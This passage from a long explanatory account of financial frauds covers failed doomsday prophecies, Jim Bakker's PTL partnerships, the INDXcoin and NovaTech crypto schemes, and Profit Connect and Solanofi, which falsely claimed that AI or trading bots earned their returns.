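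These revisions continued until May 23, when Camping announced that a spiritual judgment had taken place on May 21. His explanation was harder to disprove than the forum's, because nobody could check whether an invisible judgment had happened. He kept October 21 as the date of the physical end. He could not say how much Family Radio had taken in or spent on the prediction, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Doomsday date was miscalculated, says Harold Camping*.

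October 21 passed as well. In March 2012 Camping admitted in a letter to followers that he had been wrong, called his statement about the date sinful, and said he had no new date. He died in December 2013.

The best-known account of failed prophecy would have predicted a more stubborn response. In 1954 Dorothy Martin, a housewife near Chicago, told her followers that a flood would strike on December 21 and that flying saucers would rescue them first. The psychologist Leon Festinger and two colleagues joined the group, posing as believers, and published *When Prophecy Fails* in 1956. They wrote that when no saucers came, Martin announced that the group had spread so much light that God had called off the flood. Members who had shunned publicity then began looking for converts. Festinger attributed this to cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding a belief that the facts contradict. People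 who have sacrificed a great deal for a belief can't easily drop it, so they seek reassurance by persuading others.

*Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"* (Kelly, 2025), which draws on Festinger's newly unsealed papers, concludes that this story is largely false and that the psychologists who published it knew this. The group had been recruiting for months before the date, through magazines, letters and talks with visitors. One of the three psychologists, Henry Riecken, had let members treat him as a spiritual authority called Brother Henry. On the night itself he voiced doubts and walked out, then came back and declared that his faith was restored. Martin wrote the message about the cancelled flood only after that. She soon told a UFO magazine that she had never really expected the saucers to pick her up, and the group dissolved.

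Kelly also cites later research on other groups. A study of Pentecostals who had expected the apocalypse found no surge in recruiting after it failed to come. Failed predictions weakened enthusiasm or recruitment in a Baha'i group and among Jehovah's Witnesses. Scholars have probably overestimated how often belief survives, because groups that survive a failed prediction are easier to find and study than groups that fall apart.

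Kelly's evidence about recruiting is strong. His evidence that the belief itself ended is less direct, because it rests partly on what Martin and her closest followers left out of their later writings. They certainly went on believing in messages from aliens, and they seem to have dropped the failed date but kept the outlook that had made it believable.

Family Radio also lost donors, even though loyalists on the forum found new dates within hours. Christianity Today (2013) reported that insiders had told the Contra Costa Times that donations had fallen by almost 70% since the prediction. The network sold its three largest stations and borrowed $30 million in 2012 to cover its running costs. The 70% figure is an allegation, and other charities were also struggling, but there is no sign that the failed prediction brought in more money. A preacher who reinterprets a failed date can keep some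 believers for a while, but not necessarily their donations.

The insiders also said that Family Radio owed millions of dollars to followers who had lent it money over the years, according to Radio Survivor (2013). Those lenders had a legal right to repayment, but donors did not, and there seems to have been no general refund. Prosecutors did not charge Camping or Family Radio. A case would have been hard to bring because the billboards had gone up as promised and Camping appears to have believed their message.

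### One hotel and 66,683 partners

Jim Bakker's conviction, by contrast, rested on a promise that anyone with the sales records could check. In the 1980s he led PTL ("Praise the Lord" and "People that Love"), a television ministry that was building a Christian resort, Heritage USA. Bakker paid for the resort by selling "lifetime partnerships" at $500 to $10,000 each. Most kinds promised a free stay every year. He raised at least $158 million from about 153,000 partnerships with that promise, according to *Teague v. Bakker* (1994), a federal appeals ruling from the Fourth Circuit.

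Bakker told viewers that he would sell only 25,000 partnerships for the 500-room Grand Hotel, but he sold 66,683. Partners typically expected three nights a year, so 25,000 of them would have used 75,000 of the hotel's 182,500 annual room-nights. The partnerships he sold required about 200,000, more than the hotel could provide even if it took no other guests. Besides the Grand Hotel, PTL finished only one bunkhouse of the lodging Bakker had announced.

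Bakker spent most of the money on PTL's operating costs and his own comforts. He was warned in a November 1984 memo that PTL would have to keep covering "operating expenses from the Tower funds", money that partners had paid for a second hotel. He needed new partners' money to pay old bills, much as a Ponzi promoter does, though he owed his partners hotel rooms rather than profits. Meanwhile, he and his wife received nearly $3.5 million in bonuses, according to the indictment described by the Los Angeles Times (1988).

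Many of the partners had little money to spare. Jean Fee, a widow living on Social Security, had given $1,000. She complained to the bankruptcy judge that whenever she called for a reservation, "it takes six to nine months", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Want Free Nights at Religious Resort*.

A jury convicted Bakker of fraud and conspiracy in 1989, and the trial judge sentenced him to 45 years in prison. In 1991 an appeals court, in an opinion by Judge Wilkinson, upheld the conviction but ordered a new sentencing because the trial judge had let his own religious feelings influence the sentence. Bakker left prison in 1994. In the partners' civil suit, a jury also found him liable for fraud, and the court awarded them $129.6 million in compensatory damages and the same amount in punitive damages.

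### Supplies for the last days

After prison, Bakker renounced his teaching that God makes believers rich, and he returned to television in 2003. From Missouri, he warned viewers of coming disasters and offered them buckets of dried food in return for set donations.

Camping's followers had no reason to buy anything, because they expected either to leave the earth or to perish with it. Bakker taught that Christians would have to live through the time of trouble, so his viewers expected to need food. He could also sell it without naming a date that might pass and embarrass him. Buyers received buckets of food that kept for years, whether or not the end came. Those who never needed it would find it hard to argue that they had been cheated, much like homeowners who buy fire insurance and never have a fire. Selling food that matches its description is not fraud, though charging frightened people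 a high price for it may be exploitation.

Bakker got into trouble again when he sold a product with a health claim that regulators could test. In February 2020, as Covid was spreading, a guest on his show promoted Silver Solution, a liquid containing silver. She said it had not been tested on the new virus but had eliminated other coronaviruses within 12 hours. Missouri said in its lawsuit that Bakker and a guest had claimed the product was a cure in 11 episodes in February and March, according to Word&Way's *Jim Bakker & His Church Settle Lawsuit Over COVID-19 Claims*.

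In early March, New York's attorney general ordered Bakker to stop. The Food and Drug Administration and the Federal Trade Commission then sent him a joint letter objecting that he had no scientific proof that the product worked, the Springfield Business Journal reported. That objection applied whether or not he believed in the product. Missouri sued him and his production company, Morningside Church Productions, the same month.

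The two sides settled in June 2021 for $156,000 in restitution. That included refunds Bakker had already made, leaving him $90,000 to pay, according to Aitken's *Televangelist Jim Bakker to pay $156,000 in restitution for fake COVID-19 cure* (2021). Bakker admitted no wrongdoing, and his lawyers complained that officials had "unfairly targeted" the show (Christianity Today, 2021). Both sides said they settled to avoid the cost and uncertainty of a trial, and no court ruled on the claims. The agreement bars Bakker and his company from advertising or selling Silver Solution as a treatment for any disease, but it does not stop him from preaching about the last days or selling food for them.

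## INDXcoin and NovaTech: cryptocurrency sold through prayer groups

Eli Regalado, a Denver pastor, and his wife Kaitlyn sold fellow Christians a digital currency called INDXcoin, which they said God had told them to create. Cynthia and Eddy Petion, a Florida couple, ran NovaTech, which took in far more money by promising weekly profits from cryptocurrency trading. Its main targets included Haitian-American churchgoers. Courts have entered large civil judgments against both couples.

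A cryptocurrency is a tradable unit recorded on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain together. Almost anyone can create one and set a price for it. Gerald Payne had to mail cash to his givers at Greater Ministries to keep them believing in him, but the Regalados' buyers could see their wealth on a screen before anyone had paid them.

### From a gift of Sumcoin to a coin of their own

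A 2026 article by the nonprofit newsroom Type Investigations and MIT Technology Review gives the fullest account of INDXcoin. Its reporter interviewed the Regalados more than a dozen times. Eli had run a marketing firm and preached online to a church he called Victorious Grace. By 2021 he owed more than $160,000 in taxes, and Kaitlyn said the couple "needed a financial miracle badly." They had closed the firm because they believed God wanted them to, and had emptied Kaitlyn's retirement account while planning to nearly double the size of their house.

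In October 2021 the Regalados tried seed giving, the practice of donating to a ministry in the belief that God will return a larger sum. Kaitlyn wrote in her journal that they were to give everything "to receive 100 fold", and they say they sent their last $2,718.44 to a televangelist. About two weeks later, by their account, Eli's sister and her husband gave them some Sumcoin, a little-known cryptocurrency, though the brother-in-law warns against trusting Eli's version of events. The Regalados believed the gift was worth around $2 million. Eli says he then heard God say, "Take this to my people for a wealth transfer." Payne's preachers had promised their audiences a similar transfer in the 1990s.

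Sumcoin's official price came from a formula that tracked the 100 largest cryptocurrencies. Eli compared it to the S&P 500, the index of large American companies. But an S&P 500 fund owns shares it can sell to pay investors who leave, whereas Sumcoin had no assets behind it. No major cryptocurrency exchange listed it, so holders who wanted to sell had to find a buyer and agree on a price. One of the couple's slide decks put the official price at more than $1,200 and offered coins for $60 to $80. That discount should have worried buyers, because anyone who could get $1,200 for a coin had no reason to sell it for $80. In February 2022 alone, the couple sold more than $260,000 worth of Sumcoin.

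The Regalados had told buyers that exchanges would soon list Sumcoin. Its founder, Ty Jacobsen, then told them he didn't plan to put it on mainstream exchanges. Jacobsen accuses Eli of lying to buyers, and Eli says he was only passing on what he had heard. By June 2022 the Regalados were saying that God had given them a new instruction, to build their own coin. They paid two developers $100,000 and taught themselves the basics by typing questions such as "What is a blockchain?" into YouTube and ChatGPT.

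INDXcoin, which the Regalados gave their Sumcoin buyers as a replacement, used the same kind of formula. A planning document they commissioned listed "Christian Believers" and "less experienced crypto enthusiasts" as target customers. On their website they advertised "incredible growth with minimal risk" but also disclosed that INDXcoin did not own the coins it tracked. They offered some promoters a 30% commission, six times the rate Greater Ministries had secretly paid its recruiters.

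More than 500 people put over $3 million into INDXcoin, according to Type Investigations. The Block's *‘The Lord told us to’* puts the number of investors at more than 300. Nearly all of the 20 investors the reporter interviewed had heard about the coin from a trusted friend, relative or faith leader. Debbie and Jose Bonilla, a retired couple, learned of it from a minister and his wife, who had also invested. Starting in November 2022, the Bonillas withdrew $70,000 from their retirement accounts to buy it. Debbie thought a "God-driven vehicle" would be free of the dishonesty she associated with other cryptocurrencies. Jose said the selling point was "that you could become rich overnight."

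### The Howey test and the "utility" coin

At first the Regalados tried to list INDXcoin on established exchanges. Many exchanges have lawyers check whether a coin is a security before they list it, because the issuer of a security generally has to register it and disclose detailed financial information. American courts decide whether something is a security with the Howey test, which Florida judges had applied to Greater Ministries' pledge forms.

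The test comes from *SEC v. W. J. Howey Co.*, a 1946 Supreme Court case. The Howey company sold narrow strips of a Florida citrus grove, mostly to people who lived elsewhere and knew nothing about growing fruit. It also offered them a contract under which an affiliated firm would tend the trees, sell the crop and pay the owners their share. The Court held that the company was selling securities, not just land, because the buyers had put money into a common enterprise and expected to profit from other people's work.

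A product can be a security whatever its seller calls it. An arcade token is not a security, because people buy it to play a game, not to resell it at a profit. INDXcoin's buyers put money into a shared project, hoped the price would rise, and depended on the Regalados to build a place where they could sell their coins.

In a journal entry from mid-2022, Eli wrote that he was "freaking out" because lawyers had warned him that the coin might be a security. If it was, he wrote, he had sold it illegally to more than 100 people. He and Kaitlyn prayed with a group of advisers they called their "prophetic team" and kept selling.

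That fall the Regalados met attorney John Benemerito and decided to present INDXcoin as a "utility" coin, whose main purpose would be to give holders access to coaching, courses and merchandise on a members-only website. In a letter, Benemerito concluded that securities laws did not apply to INDXcoin because it offered buyers no "direct expectation of profits". Eli later admitted in court that he had not told Benemerito that the buyers wanted to make money, so the opinion rested on a false premise. Benemerito says that his firm bases its opinions on what clients tell it. By the time the exchange opened, the couple had launched only one course for members.

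Payne's "gift" form held up in court for a time because it left any profit up to God. The Regalados also credited God, but they had promised buyers a way to cash out and had to provide it.

### $300 million in coins and $30,000 in cash

The Regalados had trouble getting INDXcoin listed on established exchanges, so they paid a firm in India to build one, the Kingdom Wealth Exchange. They announced that it would take five weeks, but it took about six months. They also commissioned a security audit of INDXcoin's blockchain, which gave it 0 out of 10. A second audit, in March 2023, found that the earlier faults had been fixed but raised new concerns. The new score was 5.4, and Eli announced that they had "passed with flying colors".

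Even a perfect score would not have shown whether the exchange had enough liquidity, meaning money available to pay people who wanted to sell. FTX, one of the largest cryptocurrency exchanges, collapsed in November 2022 when its customers rushed to withdraw. Viewers of a live update that month asked Eli about INDXcoin's reserves, and he assured them there would be no "FTX meltdown". Months later, an investor who was a financial consultant warned him that the project was "seriously undercapitalized". Roger Gauthier, an investor who had referred others, asked Eli whether he had set money aside for people who wanted to cash out, and Eli said no.

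Eli opened the exchange on April 11, 2023, although Kaitlyn objected that the exchange still had faults. "Let's just get money in," he told her. "Let's get these people off our back."

The couple had put in $30,000 to pay sellers. Buying back every coin at the price the exchange displayed would have taken more than $300 million, so they had at most one cent for every $100 that holders saw on their screens. The Bonillas' $70,000 investment appeared as more than $716,000. If all holders had sold at once and split the cash in proportion to their coins, the Bonillas would have received about $72.

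The $30,000 was gone by the afternoon. The Regalados added $100,000, which ran out within a few hours. If the full $130,000 had been divided in the same way, the Bonillas would have received about $310.

Even if the Regalados had saved all $3.4 million they raised, it would have covered only about 1% of the $300 million in claims. The displayed price was around ten times what buyers had paid, and the Regalados had given away 90% of the supply to churches and individuals, which they regarded as sowing seed. Each free coin carried the same claim on the cash as one bought with retirement savings.

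In an ordinary market, a rush of sellers drives the price down until somebody wants to buy. The Regalados' formula based INDXcoin's price on the prices of other cryptocurrencies, so the lack of buyers did not lower it. Investors saw high balances on their screens but couldn't sell their coins. When a viewer of Eli's launch broadcast complained that his sale wasn't going through, Eli told him to be patient and said, "The Lord will provide for Himself."

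Eli and Kaitlyn had discussed limiting sales, and Eli had worried about a run on the bank. But after praying the night before the launch, he wrote in his journal, "Don't turn selling off." They suspended sales the next day. In June, with about $20,000 on hand, they let holders sell one coin a day, but stopped again after three days. Jose Bonilla asked for half of his investment back and eventually learned that there were "zero funds" to pay him. In November 2023 the Regalados closed the exchange and took the blockchain offline.

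### The Colorado ruling and the question of belief

Tung Chan, Colorado's securities commissioner, sued the couple in January 2024. She alleged that they had spent about $1.3 million, nearly 40% of what they raised, on themselves, including on jewelry, a Range Rover, cosmetic dental work and an au pair. Days later Eli posted a video admitting that they had taken $1.3 million and had "sold a cryptocurrency with no clear exit". He said part of the money went on "a home remodel that the Lord told us to do".

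The Regalados could not afford lawyers and represented themselves at a three-day trial without a jury. They argued that INDXcoin was a utility coin with a price set by an algorithm, and that consultants, lawyers and their technology provider had failed them. On September 12, 2025, Judge Heidi Kutcher ruled that INDXcoin was a security. She found that the couple had misled investors about its value and risks, where the money went and how many coins they had given away. "In reality, INDXcoin was worthless because no one wanted to buy it," she wrote. She ordered them to pay nearly $3.4 million in damages and, according to Westword, barred them from private securities transactions in Colorado for 20 years.

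The couple appealed, and the appeal was still pending in September 2026. They also still faced 40 felony counts, including theft, racketeering and securities fraud, which Denver's district attorney filed in July 2025. Eli says they will not take a plea deal because they did nothing wrong. The civil ruling doesn't settle the criminal case, in which prosecutors must prove guilt beyond a reasonable doubt.

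Investors disagree about whether the Regalados conned them, and so do the Bonillas. Jose, who reported the couple to the authorities, thinks they acted deliberately and used religion as an excuse. Debbie thinks they "got in way over their heads". Troy Bramblet, a former pastor who lost more than $18,000, still supports them. Dan Wheeler, a cryptocurrency influencer, had repeatedly warned Eli that the coin needed hundreds of millions of dollars behind it. He calls the couple "zealots" and doubts that people who truly expect God to act are scamming anyone, but he also points to how they spent their money.

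There is a good deal of evidence that they were sincere. They gave away what they say was their last money before they had a coin to sell. They estimate that they later gave away another $300,000 in cash, though by then investors were paying them. They also gave the reporter documents that made them look bad. But lawyers had warned them, and those warnings appear in the same journals as God's messages.

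Chan said she can't say whether Eli heard God, but that good intentions would not have made the sale fair to investors. "They lied and omitted key things," she said. Under *Ballard*, Kutcher could not rule on what God had said, and she did not need to, because her findings concerned money, risk and the number of coins. The couple could have disclosed these accurately whatever they believed about God's plans.

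### NovaTech's hand-typed profits

Before NovaTech, the Petions were the top American promoters of AWS Mining, which sold contracts for cryptocurrency mining, the work of verifying transactions by computer in return for new coins. AWS Mining promised returns of 15% to 20% a month, according to the New York Attorney General's *James Sues Cryptocurrency Companies for Defrauding Investors of More Than $1 Billion*. Texas's securities regulator ordered the company to stop selling in the state in November 2018, and it failed in 2019.

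Cynthia Petion publicly claimed to be a victim of AWS but privately acknowledged making over $3 million from it, according to the SEC's complaint. She then told investors that she had created NovaTech to help them recoup their losses. The Petions also brought over other leading AWS promoters, along with their followers. This time Cynthia put Texas on a list of places where NovaTech did not do business.

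She called herself "The Reverend CEO", described the company as "God's vision", and told trainee promoters that "Jesus was the best affiliate marketer in the world." NovaTech recruited in prayer groups and WhatsApp chats, with advertisements in Haitian Creole. CoinDesk's *NYAG Sues 2 Crypto Pyramid Schemes, Promoters Targeting Haitian-Americans in $1B Scam* (2024) quotes another slogan, "freedom from the plantation". Martin Zizi, a leading promoter, credited the company's owners and "the robots who's been blessing us", apparently meaning trading software.

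Investors deposited at least $99 in cryptocurrency, and every week NovaTech's website credited them with a share of its trading profits. The reported profit averaged 3.18% a week from October 2020 to November 2022, and NovaTech never reported a loss, even when cryptocurrency prices crashed in 2022. Compounded at that rate, $1,000 would grow to about $5,100 in a year. James Corbett, another promoter, told an audience to expect $5,410.

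Cynthia made up these profits, according to the SEC. Each week she typed a percentage into the website's software, which calculated every investor's gain from it. The software was not connected to any trading account. Like INDXcoin's pricing formula, her percentage produced balances unrelated to the money available to pay them.

New York's investigators found that customers deposited more than $1 billion and that NovaTech traded less than $26 million of it, or less than $2.60 of every $100. To earn 3% a week on the whole $100, the traders would have had to more than double that $2.60 every week. The SEC found that the traders lost about $18 million. It counted $650 million in deposits from more than 200,000 investors, valuing the cryptocurrency on the day each deposit arrived. The New York release gives no valuation date, and price changes may explain part of the gap between the two deposit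 totals.

INDXcoin's exchange ran out of money in a day, but NovaTech lasted almost four years because it had a steady flow of deposits with which to pay early investors. It also encouraged people to leave their profits in by waiving fees and adding rewards for balances above $25,000. Withdrawals slowed in October 2022. In February 2023 the company froze withdrawals of invested capital, and in May it halted its American operations and its website went offline. Cynthia blamed the delays partly on having to "forcibly close trades" to release people's money, though NovaTech had traded very little of it.

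### When recruiters are liable

NovaTech advertised "7 ways to get paid". A promoter earned up to 5% of what each direct recruit deposited, plus smaller cuts of the payments made to people up to nine levels further down. The highest rank carried a $100,000 bonus and required a network with at least $100 million invested, counting reinvested "profits".

Zizi directly recruited at least 30 people, and his network grew to between 120,000 and 140,000. In Corbett's defense, his lawyer said he "only had 21 direct recruits" (Spangler, 2026, *2 Long Islanders among those to forfeit profits from international cryptocurrency scheme*). By the SEC's count, those 21 led to a network of about 80,000. NovaTech spread so far because the people it recruited went on to recruit others, as in the WinCapita club in Finland.

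Several promoters kept promoting NovaTech after they had reason to stop. Regulators in British Columbia and Alberta issued fraud warnings in October 2022, and California ordered NovaTech to stop selling there in November. Zizi dismissed the California order because it was unsigned, though the regulator never posts signed copies. He testified that he had told Californians to get around it by forming companies in Wyoming, and that Cynthia had told him she used profits from good weeks to cover up bad ones. Corbett had repeatedly asked Cynthia for details of the trading and she had refused, but in January 2023 he told an interviewer that NovaTech was not a Ponzi scheme, because "I know these people."

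Corbett may have believed that, and so may many of the people below him. A fraud charge requires knowledge, recklessness or, under some provisions, carelessness. But someone who sells unregistered securities to the public and takes commissions without registering as a broker is usually breaking the law, even if he sincerely believes in the investment. The SEC sued two NovaTech promoters, John Garofano and Marsha Hadley, only for registration violations.

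Colorado also accused 12 alleged recipients of INDXcoin commissions of selling unregistered securities. A judge ordered Eli's brother-in-law to pay $15,000 and a company linked to Gauthier to pay $34,400 after neither responded to the suit. The brother-in-law denies having been part of INDXcoin, and Gauthier denies wrongdoing. Eli's father, whom the state also accused of fraud, agreed to refund $122,000 without admitting or denying liability.

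In October 2026 four promoters of NovaTech and AWS Mining, including Zizi and Corbett, agreed to pay New York nearly $6 million in total and to stay out of the securities, commodities and cryptocurrency industries. Corbett's lawyer told Newsday that Corbett had not misled anyone on purpose but was liable partly because he "didn't complete enough due diligence". Frantz Ciceron, another of the four, was a "net winner" who had done nothing wrong and was returning his profit, according to his lawyer. Charities that had profited from the New Era scheme gave up their gains in a similar way. Their repayments covered most of what the losers were owed, while the promoters' $6 million is less than 1% of what people deposited with NovaTech.

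Zizi had also accepted a $100,000 penalty in the federal case without admitting or denying the allegations, according to the SEC (2024). The court was to decide later how much more he would have to pay.

### A $1.3 billion judgment

New York sued NovaTech and the Petions in June 2024, and the SEC followed in August. By then the couple had been in Panama for about two years. They ignored the SEC's subpoenas, and in February 2026 the agency posted a notice to them about the lawsuit on its website. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Clerk's Default* (2026) records that they had not responded by March 10. The default allows the SEC to ask for judgment without a trial.

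In October 2026 New York's attorney general, Letitia James, asked the state court to order the Petions to pay $1.3 billion. The court issued the order on November 24 and banned them from the securities, commodities and cryptocurrency industries. *Founders of 'cryptocurrency Ponzi scheme' ordered to pay $1.3 billion* (Hooke, 2026) reports that the judgment also covers AWS Mining and several companies connected to NovaTech, and that none of the defendants had answered the complaint. No court has therefore heard the Petions' side, although the SEC based its account of where the money went on blockchain and payment records as well as testimony.

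The state's evidence included a private chat in which Cynthia called her investors a "cult". "People join and follow mindlessly," she wrote. "They don't think." The messages show contempt for her investors, but they don't prove she was insincere about God. New York didn't need to settle that question, because its case was based on invented trading profits.

State officials won both large judgments while federal agencies were dropping many of their cryptocurrency cases. New York may still struggle to collect. The SEC traced $5.8 million to the Petions' own accounts and believes another $35.2 million went to Eddy. Together, those sums would cover only about 3% of the judgment.

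## Profit Connect and Solanofi: AI and trading machines that did not exist

Unlike NovaTech, which traded a little of its customers' money at a loss, the Las Vegas company Profit Connect did no trading at all. Its owner, Brent Kovar, said that an AI supercomputer was earning his investors' returns. In August 2026 a federal jury convicted him over a scheme that took $24 million from at least 400 people, according to The Block's *Las Vegas businessman faces 280 years in prison* (2026). Solanofi, run by Francier Obando Pinillo, a pastor in Washington State, offered a trading bot and far higher returns. Pinillo has pleaded not guilty to criminal charges, which remain allegations.

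### A seat on the supercomputer

Kovar's mother, Joy, formed Profit Connect in May 2018, according to the SEC, which sued the company and both Kovars in July 2021. Investors bought a "seat", which the company described as "cycle time on our supercomputer system". The company promised a fixed return of 20% to 30% a year on a lump sum, with interest compounding monthly. People with less to spare could pay in as little as $50 a month, for a promised return of 15% to 20%.

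In a promotional video from February 2019, Kovar said the company had grown rich by using AI to mine bitcoin and had since moved into trading currencies and shares. He held up a computer card used for mining and said AI made such cards much more efficient by choosing what they worked on. Bitcoin miners compete by making guesses that all have the same tiny chance of winning, so AI can't improve the odds by choosing among them. Kovar also said the supercomputer could predict the market and "gets out of the trade before it loses money."

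Profit Connect promised a refund at any time and claimed reserves larger than all its investors' deposits combined. It said that profits went into federally insured accounts, and its website displayed the logos of Bank of America, Chase, Wells Fargo and Navy Federal Credit Union. One promoter told viewers that "these banks vetted us amazingly deeply". But the accounts at Chase and Navy Federal never received more than the $250 that opened them, and Wells Fargo could not find an account in the company's name. By March 2021 the company held less than 20% of the money it had raised. Even a real insured account would have protected investors only if the bank failed, because deposit insurance doesn't cover investment losses.

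Much of the pitch was about money people usually keep in reserve. The website explained step by step how to set up a self-directed IRA, a retirement account whose owner chooses the investments, and Kovar said his staff would help people move their workplace pensions. A "Home Equity" account took at least $100,000 for four years, half of it borrowed against the investor's house. An 18-year "Youth" account was meant for parents and grandparents. According to Focal News' *Las Vegas Man Sentenced to 12 Years* (2026), witnesses at trial described cashing in retirement accounts, taking out second mortgages and spending their children's college funds.

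Long-term accounts suited the Kovars because someone who has just opened an 18-year account is unlikely to ask for the money back the next month. The SEC argued that they had designed the accounts this way to postpone the collapse. Investors could follow their reported gains on a personal spreadsheet, which the company promised to update every month.

### Where the money went

The SEC found no transfer from the investors' account to a broker or to any other legitimate investment. More than $3 million, about 26% of what investors had paid in, went to the people who recruited them, although the website told investors that they paid no fees. A real fund that gave away 26% at the start would have to earn more than 60% on the rest to deliver a 20% return in one year.

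Joy Kovar, who was 86 when the SEC sued, had spent at least $1.7 million on herself by April 2021. She then moved another $1.2 million to her personal account in less than two months. The company also paid at least $440,000 for a house. Her son charged almost $353,000 to a company credit card at restaurants, grocery stores, Amazon and Costco, including more than $23,500 at Costco in one day. These details come from the SEC's civil complaint. The jury's verdict concerned only Brent Kovar.

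The SEC traced only about $629,000 going back to other investors, roughly 5% of the $12 million it had counted by then and a small share for a Ponzi scheme. In March 2021, one investor wired $193,000 with the note "Super Computer Seat time". Over the rest of that month, $458,000 went from the account that received the wire to Joy Kovar's own account, and $2,649 went to people who appeared to be investors.

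The SEC (2021) obtained a restraining order and an asset freeze that July. In February 2025 the U.S. Department of Justice announced an indictment of Brent Kovar on 18 counts, and a jury convicted him on 15 of them: 11 of wire fraud, two of mail fraud and two of money laundering. "It was all lies," prosecutors wrote before sentencing. On November 30, 2026, Judge Jennifer Dorsey sentenced him to 12 years in prison, out of a possible 280.

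Investors may recover a fair part of their money. Whale Alert's *Profit Connect owner sentenced to 12 years for $24M crypto Ponzi scheme* (2026) puts payouts approved so far at about 45.6% of accepted claims, though it only briefly summarizes another outlet's report. If that figure is right, they will do much better than the victims of Greater Ministries, probably because the freeze came while deposits were still arriving.

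### Thirty-six times the money in a year

Pinillo was the pastor of Tiempo de Poder, a Spanish-language church in Pasco, Washington. In December 2024 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), a federal regulator that pursues fraud in some cryptocurrency markets, sued him. Its *Complaint for Injunctive and Other Equitable Relief* (2024) alleges that he took at least $5.9 million from 1,516 American customers between November 2021 and December 2023. That averages about $3,900 each, compared with as much as $60,000 each at Profit Connect, but Cary reports in *Ex-Tri-Cities pastor accused of $5.9M crypto fraud* that one man put in more than $1.1 million.

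Pinillo said the idea had come to him in a dream, according to the indictment quoted in SC Media's *Pastor indicted for Christian-themed cryptocurrency pyramid scam*. He also spoke as a guest at other churches, including a Florida megachurch where he lectured on the importance of escaping poverty and then pitched Solanofi.

His explanation of how it made money kept changing. At first he said it used "leveraged staking", in which people lock up coins to earn more coins, borrow against them and repeat. Later he said he was trading on the FTX exchange. He attributed the profits to an automated trading system, which he called "a protocol designed for crypto specifically to fulfill exact functions". He called the investment "risk free" and guaranteed a profit of 34.9% a month, compounded, to customers who committed their money for 24 months.

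After one year at that rate, each dollar would have become

1.349¹² ≈ 36.3 dollars.

Profit Connect's 18-year account, at 20% a year compounded monthly, would also have multiplied a deposit about 36 times. Solanofi promised the same growth in 12 months. At 34.9% a month, $1,000 would have become about $1.3 million after two years. One of Pinillo's brochures showed it reaching just under $1 million, which works out at about 33% a month. The CFTC calculates the two-year profit at more than 400,000%, which is too high, since compounding 34.9% for 24 months gives about 132,000%. If the $5.9 million had all grown at that monthly rate for two years, Pinillo would have owed his customers about $7.8 billion.

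Customers could log in to a dashboard to see their supposed balances. One woman deposited about $36,000 in March 2022, and by February 2023 her account showed more than $1 million. At the advertised rate, it would have reached about $970,000 in 11 months, so whoever produced the balance may have applied the promised return to her deposit. NovaTech used a similar trick to produce its weekly profits.

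Anyone who brought in a new customer was to receive 15% of the deposit, and another 15% whenever that customer reinvested. Reinvesting a fictitious profit created a new commission without bringing in any new cash.

When customers tried to withdraw their money, Pinillo blamed the technology. In March 2022 a post on the website said that the dashboard had problems but that customers' profits were still growing. He allegedly told some customers that they could leave only if they found a new investor to "buy out" their account, and asked others to pay for repairs to the system. When a customer went to his church in October 2022 and begged for her money, he told her that he had none and was busy.

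By late 2023 Pinillo was telling customers that their money was stuck in FTX's bankruptcy, and he asked each of them for $1,500 towards recovering assets from the exchange. But neither he nor Solanofi appears on FTX's list of creditors. The CFTC traced about $4 million of the deposits to other people's accounts at a different exchange and found no trading on customers' behalf.

In November 2024 a grand jury indicted Pinillo on 26 counts, 25 of them for wire fraud and the other for running a money-transmitting business without a license. In July 2025 a judge kept him in jail after finding that he had contacted an alleged victim while on bail. He had asked her to help him raise $200,000 for a lawyer and denied stealing investors' money. Prosecutors also accused him of soliciting donations for an orphanage that the FBI couldn't find. The court had set his trial for March 2026, and the CFTC's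 suit was pending. Nobody seems to have reported a verdict since.

### What the machine does for the seller

Anyone who promises returns of 30% a year or 34.9% a month has to explain where they come from. If a human trader claimed never to lose, most people would suspect him of lying. But few people know what a computer can do in a market, so Kovar could claim that his computer predicted losses before they happened. Even if such a machine worked, investors could ask why its owner wanted their money. At 34.9% a month, Solanofi's bot could have turned $1,000 of Pinillo's own money into $1.3 million in two years and about $1.7 billion in four, so he would have had no reason to pay commissions for new customers. Kovar's answer was that banks kept such returns to themselves, and that Profit Connect was going to disrupt banking as Uber had disrupted taxis.

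Calling an AI "proprietary", as Profit Connect did, also gives the seller a respectable reason for secrecy. Honest trading firms guard their software too, so refusing to show the code does not prove fraud. But a firm can prove its results without revealing its method. A broker's statement lists trades without showing why a program made them, and a bitcoin miner can point to the record of its earnings on the public blockchain. The SEC never had to test Kovar's software, because bank records showed that no money had gone to a broker and that almost all incoming money was from investors.

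The supposed machine also drew attention away from its owner, Kovar. A client who knows a human adviser's name can usually look up their licence and disciplinary record. In 2010, after a fraud at another firm, the SEC won a court order barring Kovar from serving as an officer or director of a public company. In the 2019 video he introduced himself only as "Brent" and told viewers they need do nothing but "enjoy life and let the time go by."

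Pinillo, by contrast, put himself forward. His customers trusted him because he was a pastor, so he needed the bot only to explain the profits. A seller who already has a community's trust doesn't need a machine to take the place of a trusted adviser.

### A new mechanism or a new label

Kovar's earlier fraud is the best evidence that AI was only a label. According to the SEC, he had misled investors at an earlier firm, Sky Way Global, about a national network of broadcasting towers and an anti-terrorism technology. Ten years later, his false claims were about a supercomputer. Judge Dorsey said he had "been a fraudster for decades". She compared the case to Theranos, whose founder, Elizabeth Holmes, made false claims about a blood-testing machine.

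Fraudsters claimed secret sources of profit before computers existed, and John Bennett's anonymous benefactors at New Era served the same purpose. Bernard Madoff, whose Ponzi scheme collapsed in 2008, also refused to explain his trading method in any detail. He had been chairman of the Nasdaq stock exchange, so investors could trust his reputation even though they couldn't see the trades. Kovar had no such reputation, but AI may have helped him win investors' trust without one. Otherwise, he operated like other Ponzi promoters, taking deposits, reporting invented gains and paying commissions for new deposits.

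The SEC shut down Profit Connect more than a year before ChatGPT appeared, so the current excitement about AI can't explain it either. AI has become far more capable since then, and a buyer today has much better reason to believe that a program can trade well. But no program, however capable, can guarantee a fixed return, because prices still move unexpectedly, rivals copy whatever works, and a guarantee is worth only as much as the assets behind it.

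The label is still in use. In 2026 the SEC sued over another supposed AI trading platform, which it says was fake, in a case involving $12.5 million. The "Google Coin" scam comes closer to a new mechanism, because the scammers built a real AI chatbot to sell a cryptocurrency that does not exist. A chatbot can talk to thousands of buyers at once, and it has no disciplinary record for them to look up.

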